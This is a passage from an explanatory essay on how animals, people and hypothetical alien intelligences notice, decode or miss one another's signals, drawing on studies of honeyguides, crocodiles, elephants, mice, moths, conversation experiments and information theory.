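| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| Man calling his name | 26.1% | 50% |

If honeyguides had an innate liking for these calls, both calls should have worked in both places. Spottiswoode and Wood tested whether each call carries better in its home landscape by measuring how much each recording faded between 3 and 30 metres from the loudspeaker. The landscape made no real difference. Honeyguide populations across Africa also show no obvious genetic divergence, so the birds most likely learn the local call. Researchers don't yet know whether they learn it from each other.

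The birds in the two countries have much the same bodies and the same task, so the difference in meaning probably comes from their experience. This fits Bennett's condition that two parties need similar experiences to communicate. His condition that they need similar preferences fits less well, because the hunter wants honey and the bird wants wax. But both want the nest opened, and that seems to be enough for them to communicate.

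Hunters should find more nests if they use the local call. Hadza hunters find about 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide and 0.5 without one. Using the response rates in the table, Spottiswoode and Wood calculated that a hunter in Tanzania who uses the local whistle should find 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 2.8 nests an hour. One who used the Yao call would find about 1.2. Hunters therefore have a good reason to keep using the local call, even if another sound would have worked equally well had everyone started with it.

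The calls may not be entirely arbitrary, though. The Hadza hunt game on the same trips, and some of the men said they whistle partly to "sound like birds". The Yao hunters in the study area do not hunt mammals and worry more about meeting elephants, buffalo and lions, so an obviously human call may help by scaring these animals off. Spottiswoode and Wood did not test how mammals respond to either call. If this explanation is right, the Hadza's prey mistake for birdsong the same whistle that honeyguides recognize as an invitation.

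### Crocodiles and crying babies

A honeyguide and a hunter both benefit when the bird understands the hunter's call, but a crocodile that responds to a baby's cry may be looking for prey. In *Crocodile perception of distress in Hominid baby cries*, Thévenet, Papet and colleagues (2023) played cries to four groups of Nile crocodiles at a zoo in Morocco and counted how many animals turned towards the loudspeaker or approached it. The 24 cries came from infant bonobos, infant chimpanzees, human babies having a bath and human babies having a vaccination, with six from each. Some of the apes were begging from a mother close by, while others were in more stressful situations, such as a conflict with another animal.

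The researchers measured 18 features of each cry. The crocodiles responded most to rough cries, in which the vocal folds vibrate irregularly, and to cries with more energy at high frequencies. Both features tend to increase with distress in mammals. The average pitch of a cry did not predict the crocodiles' response.

Thévenet and colleagues reanalysed ratings from an earlier study in which people judged the distress in the same cries, and found that people relied mainly on pitch. Bonobo infants have very high voices, so people rated their cries as the most distressed, although the infants had cried in both mild and stressful situations.

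Human parents can probably judge their baby's distress well enough by pitch, because a distressed baby's cry becomes higher as well as rougher, and parents usually know how high their own baby's voice is. Judging distress by pitch fails with bonobos because their voices are higher to begin with. Given Bennett's argument, we would expect this kind of mistake from observers who assume that others are like themselves.

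However, the evidence that crocodiles judge distress better than people is not strong. The crocodiles' response rates did not differ significantly between the four types of cry, so the claim depends on the acoustic features that predicted the response. The researchers played no control sound because they had few crocodiles and wanted to limit the number of playbacks. They also tested crocodiles in groups, so some animals may have copied others. Crocodiles hear high frequencies poorly, and bonobo cries reach 10,000 hertz (vibrations per second), so the crocodiles and the people may not have heard quite the same sounds.

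It is also unclear what the cries meant to the crocodiles. Some approached underwater, as a hunting crocodile might, and some tried to bite the loudspeaker. Others stopped a few tens of centimetres away from it. Adult crocodiles protect their own young, so the researchers could not rule out that some came to help. But a predator has its own reasons to detect distress, even if it shares none of the infant's interests.

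### Sounds that people missed

Human hearing covers roughly 20 to 20,000 hertz (Hz), and other species make and use sounds outside this range.

People have kept elephants for thousands of years without hearing some of their calls. In 1981, Rickye and Henry Heffner found that an elephant could detect sounds as low as 17 Hz, and wondered how it used that ability. According to AskNature's *Trunk emits infrasonic calls*, the other clue to these calls came when the biologist Katharine Payne noticed "a palpable throbbing in the air like distant thunder" near elephants, although she could hear nothing. It reminded her of standing beside the largest organ pipe in her church.

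For *Infrasonic calls of the Asian elephant (Elephas maximus)*, Payne, Langbauer and Thomas (1986) recorded two groups of captive elephants. Most of the calls they found had frequencies of 14 to 24 Hz and lasted 10 to 15 seconds. With the nearest elephant five metres away, they measured the calls at 85 to 90 decibels, about as loud as a lawnmower.

The Press (1986), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that elephant watchers had always wondered how herds far apart seemed to coordinate their movements. Payne thought infrasonic calls might be the answer. A later experiment, *African Elephants Respond to Distant Playbacks*, showed that elephants react to such calls from far away.

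Researchers knew that male mice make ultrasonic calls but missed the structure of those calls. The males call at 30,000 to 110,000 Hz when they meet a female or smell her urine. Most researchers had recorded them with detectors tuned to a narrow band of frequencies, which could measure how much a mouse called but not the details of the sound. For *Ultrasonic Songs of Male Mice*, Holy and Guo (2005) recorded 45 males with a microphone that had a much wider range.

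Holy and Guo found that the mice produced about ten syllables a second, of several distinct types, and repeated some sequences as phrases. Sudden jumps in pitch distinguished the types, and the same kinds of jump appeared across the 45 males. The calls resembled birdsong when the researchers lowered the pitch by several octaves without slowing the recordings down. The older detectors could distinguish calling from silence but not one syllable from another, so in Bennett's terms their vocabulary was too small.

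Biologists still disagree about what the songs do. Hammerschmidt, Radyushkin and colleagues (2009), in *Female mice respond to male ultrasonic ‘songs’ with approach behaviour*, found that females approached a loudspeaker playing male songs, but not one playing pups' calls or artificial whistles. Peng, Zani and colleagues (2026), in *Courtship vocalizations of male mice do not always attract females*, found no such attraction in three experiments with 48 females bred from wild mice. The females did not prefer complex syllables to simple ones, or natural songs to silence, and adding male scent made no difference.

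Wild ancestry alone cannot explain the conflicting results, because some earlier experiments with wild-derived mice did find that the song attracted females. The song may work best when the male is present, since females in other studies preferred males that could call over males that experimenters had silenced. Researchers can find structure in an animal's song, as they have with whales, without learning what the song is for. Anyone who tries to translate animal calls by machine faces the same problem.

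Biologists have long known that changes in water pressure make plants vibrate at ultrasonic frequencies. Researchers found only recently that the clicks of a drying plant travel through the air and are probably loud enough for a moth to hear from a few metres away. In *Female moths incorporate plant acoustic emissions into their oviposition decision-making process*, Seltzer, Zer Eshel and colleagues (2026) tested whether moths use these clicks when they choose where to lay their eggs.

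The female Egyptian cotton leafworm moth prefers fresh tomato plants to dry ones. Seltzer and colleagues put groups of about 11 females in a box with a choice of two sides and counted the clusters of eggs on each side:

| Choice offered | Clusters per night |
|---|---|
| Fresh plant or dry plant | 2.2 on the fresh plant, 0.9 on the dry one |
| Recorded clicks or silence, with no plants | 1.1 on the clicking side, 0.4 on the silent side |
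| The same choice for deafened moths | 0.7 on the clicking side, 1.0 on the silent side (no significant difference) |
| Fresh plants on both sides, with clicks on one | 1.8 on the silent side, 1.1 on the clicking side |

The moths therefore preferred the clicks when there was no plant, and avoided them when there were plants on both sides. The researchers suggest that clicks in an empty box indicate that a plant is there, whereas clicks beside a visible, fragrant plant indicate that the plant is dry. If so, one stimulus can have two meanings for the same animal, depending on what else the animal senses. The avoidance result is less certain, because the team ran that experiment twice and the second run was not statistically significant by itself.

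Clicking male moths on one side of the box had no significant effect on where females laid their eggs, which suggests that the females were not responding to just any clicking sound. The recordings in the two-sided box played 60 clicks a minute, more than a single young plant makes, but moths also laid eggs near the loudspeaker in a longer box when it played 30 clicks a minute. The researchers measured up to 20 clicks a minute above a tray of 45 drying seedlings, so a moth might well hear 30 in a dense patch of plants.

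Seltzer and colleagues think the clicks are probably a cue rather than a signal. If so, the plants were not sending a message, but people had still missed a source of information that may matter to a moth's offspring.

### Task, ancestry or hearing?

The cuckoo study lets us partly separate a shared task from shared ancestry, because brood parasites threaten some birds and not others. A species' task seems to affect whether it makes the whine. Feeney and colleagues compared places by the number of links between brood parasites and their hosts. In places with more links than the global median, 20 of 26 species whine at brood parasites, compared with 2 of 24 in places with fewer. The pattern held in nearly all their analyses that accounted for how closely the species are related.

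The yellow warbler fits this explanation too. It has a special call for its brood parasite, the brown-headed cowbird, but the call is not a whine. It sends warblers back to the nest to block the cowbird's way. With most brood parasites in the study, the host loses all its chicks, whereas some of the warbler's own chicks can grow up alongside a cowbird. Cowbirds may also destroy the eggs of hosts that reject theirs, so calling in a mob might make things worse.

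The response to the whine depends less on the birds' task. When the team put out a cuckoo model and the local birds began to whine, most of the species that came were passerines, the large group that includes all songbirds. Passerines that cuckoos never use as hosts were as likely to come as those that cuckoos do use. This suggests that passerines inherited a sensitivity to this type of sound, which resembles the distress calls of many species. A shared task is still possible, because non-hosts may have some other reason to investigate a disturbance.

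A shared task and a similar sound are sometimes not enough to make an animal respond to another species' call. Thévenet and colleagues describe experiments in which female mule deer and white-tailed deer responded to the distress calls of other young mammals only after researchers shifted the calls into the pitch range of a fawn. *Effect of pitch range on dogs' response* (Root-Gutteridge, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) discusses the idea that a call contains "rejection markers", such as the wrong pitch, that lead a listener to ignore it.

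This is probably the closest animal parallel to Bennett's claim that agents filter out what is irrelevant to them. A deer has little use for the cry of another species' young and normally ignores it. But it seems to filter by pitch rather than relevance, so it also responds to an irrelevant cry at the right pitch. A filter like this could also shut out something important that falls outside its pitch range.

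Human hearing was the first obstacle to noticing these signals from elephants, mice and plants. People's tasks still gave them reason to care about some of what they missed. A tomato grower wants to know which plants are dry, perhaps as much as the moth does, and Payne hoped that understanding elephants' calls would help save the animals from extinction. Most people have no comparable use for the songs of mice, and would probably carry on as before if they could hear them.

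Honeyguides in Mozambique can hear the Hadza whistle, and the whistle would be useful to them if a Hadza hunter came there to look for honey, but they have had no chance to learn what it means. If we only saw a bird ignore the whistle, we could easily conclude, wrongly, that the whistle was no use to it. To check, we would have to give the bird some experience of whistling hunters and see whether its behaviour changed.

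We also can't conclude from these examples that the limits of human hearing are the usual obstacle. They are all cases that people eventually discovered, and a sound outside human hearing is relatively easy to discover with the right microphone. A better microphone won't help if people can hear a signal but take it for background noise, so such signals could be common without appearing in any list of discoveries.

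## How does anyone notice that something is a signal?

People often tilt coffee cups without meaning anything by it. When Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of communication, tilts a cup to ask for a refill, something about the tilt has to show both that he wants more coffee and that he is trying to communicate. In The Psychologist, he points out that eye gaze and body language often make the intention to communicate obvious when people are face to face.

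*Noticing* a signal (realising that it is one) comes before *decoding* it (recovering its form) and *interpreting* it (learning what it is for). The signalling games that Skyrms studied leave out noticing because the receiver has a signal in front of it from the start.

A receiver can also respond to a signal without noticing that it is one. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025) simulated agents that learned to take a different action for each handwritten digit they saw. The agents then began to see one another's drawings through the same visual system, with nothing to mark them as drawings. When senders gained by tricking receivers into acting, they learned to draw convincing digits, which worked because the receivers took them for real digits. But this requires the sender to produce something the receiver already responds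 to. To communicate something new, a sender has to get the receiver to notice that it is a signal.

### A game with no channel

Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie designed the embodied communication game to test whether people can tell that something is a signal without eye contact or words (*Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, 2009). Two strangers play over a computer network. Each moves a stick man around a box of four squares, which the computer colours red, blue, green or yellow at random. Players can see both stick men move, but until the round ends they see only the colours in their own box. They score a point if they finish on the same colour, and the two boxes always have at least one colour in common.

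The players can communicate only by moving, which they also have to do to reach a square. A pair's final score is its longest unbroken run of points, so lucky guesses don't produce a high score.

Five of the 12 pairs played for more than 40 minutes without ever communicating. Their best runs were between 3 and 7 points, compared with 14 to 83 for the other seven pairs.

Five of the successful pairs developed their signals in much the same way. Both players first settled on a default colour, usually red, and went straight to it whenever they had it. This raised their score without any communication, but it could work in only about half the rounds, because each player's box of four random squares has no red about a third of the time. Eventually, a player with no red did something odd, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box, to mean "no red". The partner could not tell which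 colour to choose instead, but realised that the movement was a message and tried something other than red. With repetition, the movement came to mean a particular second colour, and the players then easily agreed on movements for the other two. In the remaining two successful pairs, one player invented a whole code and kept using it until the other understood it.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues then ran the game with 12 new pairs and made the default colour useless. Whenever a pair scored on a colour, that colour was not available to both players in the next round. The codes from the first run would have worked just as well under this rule, but only two pairs developed a code.

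In 17 pairs across both runs, a player seemed to be trying to signal by repeating a movement in successive rounds. The partner noticed in all six pairs that had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that didn't. A player who is expected to head for red has no reason to go back and forth, so the movement stands out, but without a default colour it is hard to tell from aimless wandering.

These figures probably understate how often players noticed, because the researchers counted a signal as noticed only if the pair then built a code from it. The six pairs with a default colour may have been better players to begin with. But the second run supports the same explanation, because in that run the researchers decided which pairs could benefit from a default colour.

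The players had the same kind of body, the same task and the same interest in winning, so they were about as similar as Bennett could require, yet many still failed. It helped to have a firm expectation of what the partner would otherwise do. Players could recognise a movement as a signal because it seemed to have no purpose, whereas Bennett suggests that such behaviour will look mindless to us. Someone listening to an unknown intelligence would have no expectation of what it would otherwise do.

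Signals between animals may be harder to recognise than signals between people, if nothing marks them as signals. *The evolution of communication* argues that communication normally has to develop from a cue or from coercion, because a signal and its response are unlikely to appear at the same time. In the game, however, people began to communicate without either. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, attribute this to an ability to express the intention to communicate, which they think is probably unique to humans.

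Once people can recognise that intention, almost anything can be a signal. In *Managing the Multiplicity of Meaning*, Foster and Cartmill mention the tilt of a cap and a cryptic mark on a tree. At a party, one of them got a colleague to move a bottle by gently tugging the tablecloth, and the colleague understood because they were clearing up. Human signals therefore share no physical feature that an outsider could use to identify them. Foster and Cartmill also caution that researchers who study ape gestures may have overlooked subtler communication, because they have usually looked for simple, reliable links between a gesture and a meaning.

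### Finding another person by touch

In the embodied communication game, players knew which stick man was their partner. In 2009, Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published an experiment in which people had to work out which object was the other person. Two people in separate places each moved a cursor along the same invisible line and felt a tap on a finger whenever their cursor touched something. It could be the other person's cursor, a stationary object or a lure that copied the other person's movements at a fixed distance, and all three felt the same. Participants had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

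About two thirds of participants' clicks were on their partner, and about a quarter were on the moving lure. But in any single encounter, they were no more likely to click on their partner than on the lure. They clicked on their partner more often because they met their partner more often. When the two cursors touched, both people felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting. When someone touched the lure, the other person felt nothing and moved on.

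The participants therefore found each other partly because each was responding to the other, not just because either could recognise a person. In a 2014 version of the experiment by Tom Froese, Hiroyuki Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami, people were more likely to identify their partner correctly and to report a clear sense of the partner's presence when the two had coordinated their movements.

This fits Bennett's condition that two parties can communicate only if they can affect each other. It also suggests that eavesdroppers are at a disadvantage. The sender does not know they are there or respond to anything they do, so to them the sender is more like the moving lure.

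### Conversations that stop making sense

People can miss a problem even when they know they are receiving messages. But people expect such problems to be noticed. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) told 20 students and professors about a person who suddenly starts talking as if to someone else, and all 20 expected the listener to notice.

In two studies, pairs of students chatted by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times during the chat, for 30 seconds each time, the software secretly connected each student to someone from another pair, who was discussing a cartoon of different people. In one study, the students were looking for colour differences between two versions of their cartoon. In the other, they discussed which of the five people they would most and least like to spend a day with.

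Afterwards, the researchers explained that some chats had been crossed and offered students $3 for correctly saying which group they were in. Between 27% and 42% failed to notice the crossing, depending on the study and which students the researchers excluded.

Of the 40 students whose chats were crossed, 26 said so, but some of them probably guessed, since 6 of 20 students in control groups also said their chats were crossed when they were not. If students who noticed nothing said "crossed" as often as the control groups did, only about half of the 40 noticed. The groups were small, so this is a rough estimate.

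The students missed crossings that were not hard to see. Four judges who knew what the study was about tried to pick out the crossed chats from the transcripts. They misclassified only 1 of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first study and 4 of the 20 from the second.

Crossed chats vary in how incoherent they are, so Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2015), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, inserted false lines instead. For example, a woman's partner might see a line in which she seemed to call Einstein an icon "for men like me". When the inserted line implied the wrong gender, two thirds of the students included in the analysis correctly said that their chat contained an inserted message. When the researchers gave everyone a transcript and told them that it contained a false line, 35% still could not locate it to within three lines.

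The same thing happens in speech. According to Yeshiva University, 30 people each had a face-to-face conversation in which the other person, who was secretly working for the researchers, said "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" after eight minutes. *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016) reports that most of them didn't notice.

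Some of these people may have noticed at the time and then forgotten, or decided that asking would be rude. Galantucci and Roberts suggest another explanation, which is that listeners expect what they hear to be relevant and so find a way to make sense of it. This is close to Bennett's idea that we interpret others by assuming they have much the same goals as we do. The assumption usually helps, but it can also keep us from noticing that the other party is talking about something else. Someone who expects an AI system or an animal to think like a person could make this mistake for a long time.

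### Does the task decide what we notice?

For his claim that an agent's solution filters out what is irrelevant to it, Bennett cites two studies of human attention.

In the first, Flowers, Warner and Polansky (1979), in *Response and encoding factors in "ignoring" irrelevant information*, showed people one, two or three copies of a digit. Some people had to respond to how many digits there were, and others to which digit it was. On the difficult displays the two conflicted, as when two 3s appeared side by side. The researchers measured how much the conflict slowed people down, and varied how they gave their answers:

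| How people answered | Delay when counting the digits | Delay when reading the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Saying the number | 50 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds |
| Sorting cards into piles | 19 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Tapping that many times with a pen | None | 23 milliseconds |
| Saying "duh" that many times | 7 milliseconds (not significant) | 29 milliseconds |

The pen result for reading comes from a second attempt with more practice, because the first found no clear delay with digits.

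When people saw two 3s, they could not ignore the 3s if they had to say "two", but they could if they only had to tap twice. So a person's task, including the kind of response it requires, affects what they can ignore. This supports part of Bennett's claim. However, the 3s were equally irrelevant in both cases, so irrelevance alone was not enough to filter them out. Flowers and colleagues also measured delays, not awareness, though they informally observed that several people who read the digits aloud were "scarcely aware" of how many there were.

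The second study, by Theodore Zanto and Adam Gazzaley, recorded brain activity while people tried to remember some stimuli and ignore others. People remembered the relevant stimuli better when their brains responded less to the irrelevant ones. *Top-Down Suppression* (Zanto and Rissman, 2015) uses "suppression" to mean turning down the brain's representation of irrelevant information. The brain has to represent something before it can turn that representation down, so suppression is not evidence that people can't perceive what is irrelevant to them.

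Later research supports the idea that learning guides attention. People can learn to suppress a place where distractions often appear. *Learning to suppress a distractor is not affected by working memory load* indicates that they learn this even while holding something else in memory, so the learning may not be deliberate. Won, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *Memory precision for salient distractors decreases with learned suppression*, found that people remember a distracting object less precisely once they have learned to suppress it.

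Some information is harder to suppress because it matters to people for reasons outside the task they are given. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can irrelevant self‐related information in working memory be actively suppressed?*, had people memorise the colours of shapes and ignore the shapes themselves. People did not suppress the shapes they associated with themselves. This fits Bennett's broad notion of a task, which includes much more than an experimenter's instructions.

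People can fail to notice a visible object while attending to something else, which is called *inattentional blindness*. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published an experiment in which people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. People who counted passes by the team in black were more likely to notice the gorilla, which was also black, than people who counted passes by the team in white.

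This supports Bennett more strongly than either of the studies he cites, because the viewers' task affected whether they noticed something at all. But viewers who watch the video again without counting easily see the gorilla. Some who said they missed it may also have seen more than they reported. In 2025, Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Howard Egeth and Ian Phillips found that people who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still guess features of the unexpected object, such as its colour or position, better than chance.

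People suppress irrelevant things and often fail to notice them, but none of these experiments shows that they could never notice them. In each case, a change of task was enough to make them notice, or probably would have been. The judges who read the crossed chats easily spotted what the students had missed, but they knew what to look for. If nobody suspects that a signal exists, nobody has a reason to change tasks, and people could go on missing it indefinitely even though they can perceive it.

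### What it takes to recognise another agent

Bennett's 2025 thesis gives a more general account of why one agent might fail to recognise another. The account relies on *causal identities*. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) defines a causal identity as a policy that classifies the interventions of a particular thing. For example, someone who lives with a cat learns which noises in the house come from the cat and which come from the pipes. Bennett holds that an agent must meet two preconditions to form a causal identity for something else.

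The first is *scale*, meaning enough capacity to tell the other's effects apart from everything else that happens. An agent without it may end up with several incomplete and overlapping classifications instead of one, which Bennett calls a "hall of mirrors". For example, a person might hear a dozen kinds of noise and never realise that one cat was making them all. Bennett compares this to language models that could do arithmetic with short numbers but not with long ones, which suggested to him that they had learned fragments of arithmetic rather than a general rule.

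The second precondition is *incentive*, a reason for the agent to make the effort. If the cat never steals food or needs letting out, its noises may never be worth sorting. Bennett ties incentive to belonging to a collective. For instance, two organisms must belong to the same ecosystem and be able to affect each other. If either precondition fails, he argues, the other agent's behaviour will look like random noise, and intelligent beings could be all around us without our noticing.

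Scale is the easier of the two to test, because researchers can measure what an animal or a detector can tell apart. It resembles the requirement that an agent's vocabulary contain the right distinctions. It also explains how better equipment can help, as it did with the calls of elephants and mice.

Incentive is more doubtful. Bennett himself observes that people attribute intentions and desires to the sun, trees and mountains. He attributes this to our survival depending so heavily on people and other animals that we use our own motives to predict everything else. If so, people tend to see agents where there are none, which might help them notice an unfamiliar intelligence. The students who thought their ordinary chats had been crossed made a similar mistake after an experimenter gave them a reason to be suspicious.

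It is also unclear what counts as a collective, since Bennett writes only that the two parties must be part of the same one "in some sense". Astronomers distinguish many kinds of star that they will never affect. If a collective can include both astronomers and those stars, the term excludes almost nothing. If it cannot, people can evidently learn to classify things outside their collective. Bennett also asks how different two agents can be before neither can recognise the other, but does not answer.

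Chris Fields and Michael Levin reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper on the origin and distribution of life, but they started from physics rather than tasks. They combined a theorem by the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen with the free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings. In their view, every complex system that persists is an agent to some degree, and no sharp line separates living things from the rest. The apparent absence of extraterrestrial life may then be due more to our limited ability to recognise unfamiliar kinds of mind than to their rarity.

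Bennett takes the agreement as support for his claims because Fields and Levin began from different premises. The support is weak, because neither argument rests on an observation of an intelligence that people had failed to recognise. The two arguments are also not entirely independent. Bennett explains incentive using the idea that the same dynamics recur in collectives of every size, and his thesis cites earlier work by Fields and Levin for that idea.

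They also differ on how common unrecognised agents would be. If Fields and Levin are right that agency is a matter of degree and extends to everything that persists, people constantly overlook agents, including rocks. Most of those agents would have very little to communicate. Bennett's argument requires a less common kind of agent, one whose behaviour is complex enough to carry meaningful signals but too unfamiliar for people to tell from noise.

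## Does an efficient message look like noise?

Bennett's 2021 paper gives another reason why people might mistake a signal for noise, one that applies even when the sender's task is much like ours. Sending and storing data takes resources, so another intelligence might compress its messages, rewriting them in fewer symbols by removing their predictable parts. This removes the patterns by which eavesdroppers usually recognise a message.

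### A code for a café

Suppose a café sends its supplier a codeword for every drink it sells. Half the drinks are tea, a quarter are coffee, an eighth are juice and an eighth are water, and no sale affects the next.

| Drink | Probability | Plain code | Short code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| Coffee | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| Juice | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| Water | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

The plain code uses two bits (binary digits) for every drink. The short code gives the most common drink the shortest codeword, and averages ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per drink. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the supplier can tell where each one ends. The sequence tea, coffee, tea, juice, tea, tea, coffee, water becomes 01001100010111.

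Someone who intercepted the plain code would notice that only about 31% of the digits were 1s. In the short code, a codeword starts with 0 half of the time, because half the drinks are tea. If it starts with 1, the drink is coffee half of the time, so the second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the third, if there is one. Every digit of the short code is therefore as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, even to someone who has seen all the earlier digits.

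Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, showed that no code can do better than this on average. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so tea carries 1 bit, coffee 2, and juice and water 3 each. The average, called the *entropy* of the source, is 1.75 bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes the general link between prediction and compression, in which a model that assigns probability p to an outcome can be used to encode it in roughly log(1/p) bits.

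A coded message looks perfectly random only if the sender's table accounts for everything predictable about its messages. If customers started buying all four drinks equally often and the café kept its short code, it would use 2.25 bits per drink, and two thirds of the digits would be 1s. If customers tended to copy the person in front of them, the digits would also contain a pattern.

### The shortest description

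Shannon's measure requires a source with known probabilities. For a single string of digits, mathematicians use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. The first million binary digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

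Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. But nobody can write a program that works out the Kolmogorov complexity of any given string. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan (2016) explain why in *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox*. Suppose a short program could search through all strings of a million digits and print the first one that has no shorter description. That program would be a shorter description of the string, which is a contradiction.

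Bennett cites Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan when he suggests that we might mistake an advanced intelligence's signals for noise. They agree that compressed messages may look like noise, but they argue that real senders can't compress messages perfectly, so patterns can remain. They propose several tests to find these patterns.

One of their tests compares how often values of different sizes occur in a sequence with how often they would occur by chance. When they tried it on sequences that mixed random numbers with a simple repeating rule, it detected changes in the proportions. They did not try it on a compressed message, which would have been a harder test.

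Their argument also has a gap, because a pattern can exist without anyone having a practical way to find it. The digits of π look random in ordinary statistical tests, although a fixed rule determines every digit. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the difficulty of recognising that a string has a short description is closely connected with whether secure cryptography is possible, and neither question is settled. Most cryptographers believe that a short program can produce digits that no feasible test could tell from coin tosses. If they are right, a message could look like noise to us without being close to perfectly compressed.

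Encryption also makes a message look like noise, but deliberately. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, notes that the more secure a channel is, the more its signal resembles noise, though an outsider might still be able to tell that communication is going on.

### A message like the glow of a warm object

The café's digits still have to be sent as a physical signal, which might be recognizable as a message even if the digits are not. Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The physical limits of communication*, argued that the most efficient electromagnetic signal would look natural too.

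Lachmann and colleagues imagined a long tube with perfectly reflecting inner walls. The sender can set up any arrangement of light inside it, and the sender and receiver have agreed which message each arrangement stands for. They fixed the average energy per message and worked out which mixture of arrangements carries the most information. Shannon's formula for information has the same form as the formula for entropy in physics, so physicists already knew the answer. In the best mixture, the light has the spectrum of a *black body*, an object that absorbs all the light that falls on it and glows only because of its temperature. If the sender opens one end of the tube, the light escapes as a transmission that carries the same information.

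The maximum rate depends on the power P, the areas of the transmitter and receiver, and the distance d between them:

maximum rate ∝ (transmitter area × receiver area / d²)^¼ × P^¾

A one-watt transmitter with an area of one square metre can send at most 1.61 × 10²¹ bits per second to a receiver of the same size one metre away, more than a trillion times the speed of a gigabit internet connection. At that rate, the signal would look like the glow of an object at about 86 kelvin (−187 °C), so most of its energy would be infrared rather than radio.

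The result requires a sender that controls every detail of the light and a receiver that knows the code and can measure the energy, timing, polarisation and direction of every photon. The light must also travel undisturbed. Lachmann and colleagues call their work a thought experiment and acknowledge that they have found an upper limit without showing how to reach it.

Most real receivers cannot measure the direction of individual photons precisely. Without that information, the limit for one watt falls to 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, and the best spectrum becomes that of a one-dimensional black body. The same limit applies to broadcasts, where the sender does not know who is listening or where they are.

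The one-dimensional spectrum weakens the disguise because it levels off at low frequencies, while the glow of an ordinary black body fades with the square of the frequency. Lachmann and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a 1999 preprint that the one-dimensional spectrum "is easily distinguished from the three-dimensional case". They left this remark out of the 2004 abstract, although the equations for the two spectra did not change. An eavesdropper is more likely to pick up a broadcast than a beam aimed at someone else, so the one-dimensional spectrum may matter more for Bennett's argument.

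Hippke (2019) objects in *Interstellar communication network* that even the one-dimensional spectrum is best only when the receiver catches all the power the sender transmits. Over interstellar distances, a receiver normally catches a tiny fraction of it. The best spectrum then rises steadily towards the highest frequency the equipment can use, though researchers have not yet worked out how some practical losses would change it.

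Hippke adds that most astronomical objects are not perfect black bodies. Stars, for example, have dark lines in their spectra where gases absorb particular colours. A sender that reached the theoretical ideal might therefore stand out because its spectrum was too perfect. Such a spectrum would justify a closer look but would not prove that there was a sender, because the cosmic microwave background (the faint radiation left over from the early universe) and some white dwarf stars are natural exceptions.

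### Why real messages repeat themselves

Suppose interference flips the first digit of the café's message, so that 01001100010111 becomes 11001100010111. The supplier now reads juice, tea, juice, tea, tea, coffee, water, which is seven drinks instead of eight. In a perfectly compressed code, almost any string of digits has a meaning, so the supplier can't tell from the message alone that it was damaged.

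Engineers deal with this by putting some predictability back in. The café could add a check digit after every seven digits, chosen so that each block of eight contains an even number of 1s. The supplier would then notice any single error in a block. But an eavesdropper who cut the stream into eights would find an even number of 1s in every block, and the chance of this happening in 20 blocks of coin tosses is about one in a million. The eavesdropper would not know the block length in advance, but could try many.

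Receivers also have to find where a message starts, so senders often repeat a fixed pattern at regular intervals. An eavesdropper can look for this repetition without knowing what follows the pattern.

*Challenges in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2018) describes error-control coding as essential for communicating with space probes but presumably not feasible for first contact, because the two sides cannot agree on a code beforehand. The senders in Bennett's scenario are talking to one another, so they could agree on a code and would probably need one. Their signals would then contain more than the compressed message.

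We might still not notice the extra digits, because modern codes spread their redundancy over thousands of digits, where it is much harder to find than in blocks of eight, and interference would blur it further. Under their assumptions, which include a channel without noise, Lachmann and colleagues are right that any regularity in a signal means the sender could have been more efficient. Over a real, noisy channel, a sender that removed every regularity would lose messages.

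### Finding the sender instead of the message

A transmission's source can be easy to notice even when its content is hard to tell from noise. For example, anyone in a room can hear where radio static is coming from, even though the static is meaningless.

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have mostly looked for signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source produces anything so narrow. But human technology has moved away from such signals, towards mobile phones, WiFi and other systems that spread their power over a wide band. Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, warns that the usual searches could discard the combined radio leakage of a civilisation like ours as unstructured noise. This is a concrete version of Bennett's worry, and it does not require unusually good compression. Millions of unrelated transmitters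 together look like noise from far away, even if each one is easy to recognise close up.

Garrett then lists ways to identify such a source without decoding its signal. It would be extremely compact and would move across the sky with a nearby star. It might brighten and dim as its planet turned. Its spectrum might have sharp edges where a permitted frequency band ends, whereas distant galaxies usually have smooth spectra. A signal that used a limited band efficiently could look random inside the band and still have those edges.

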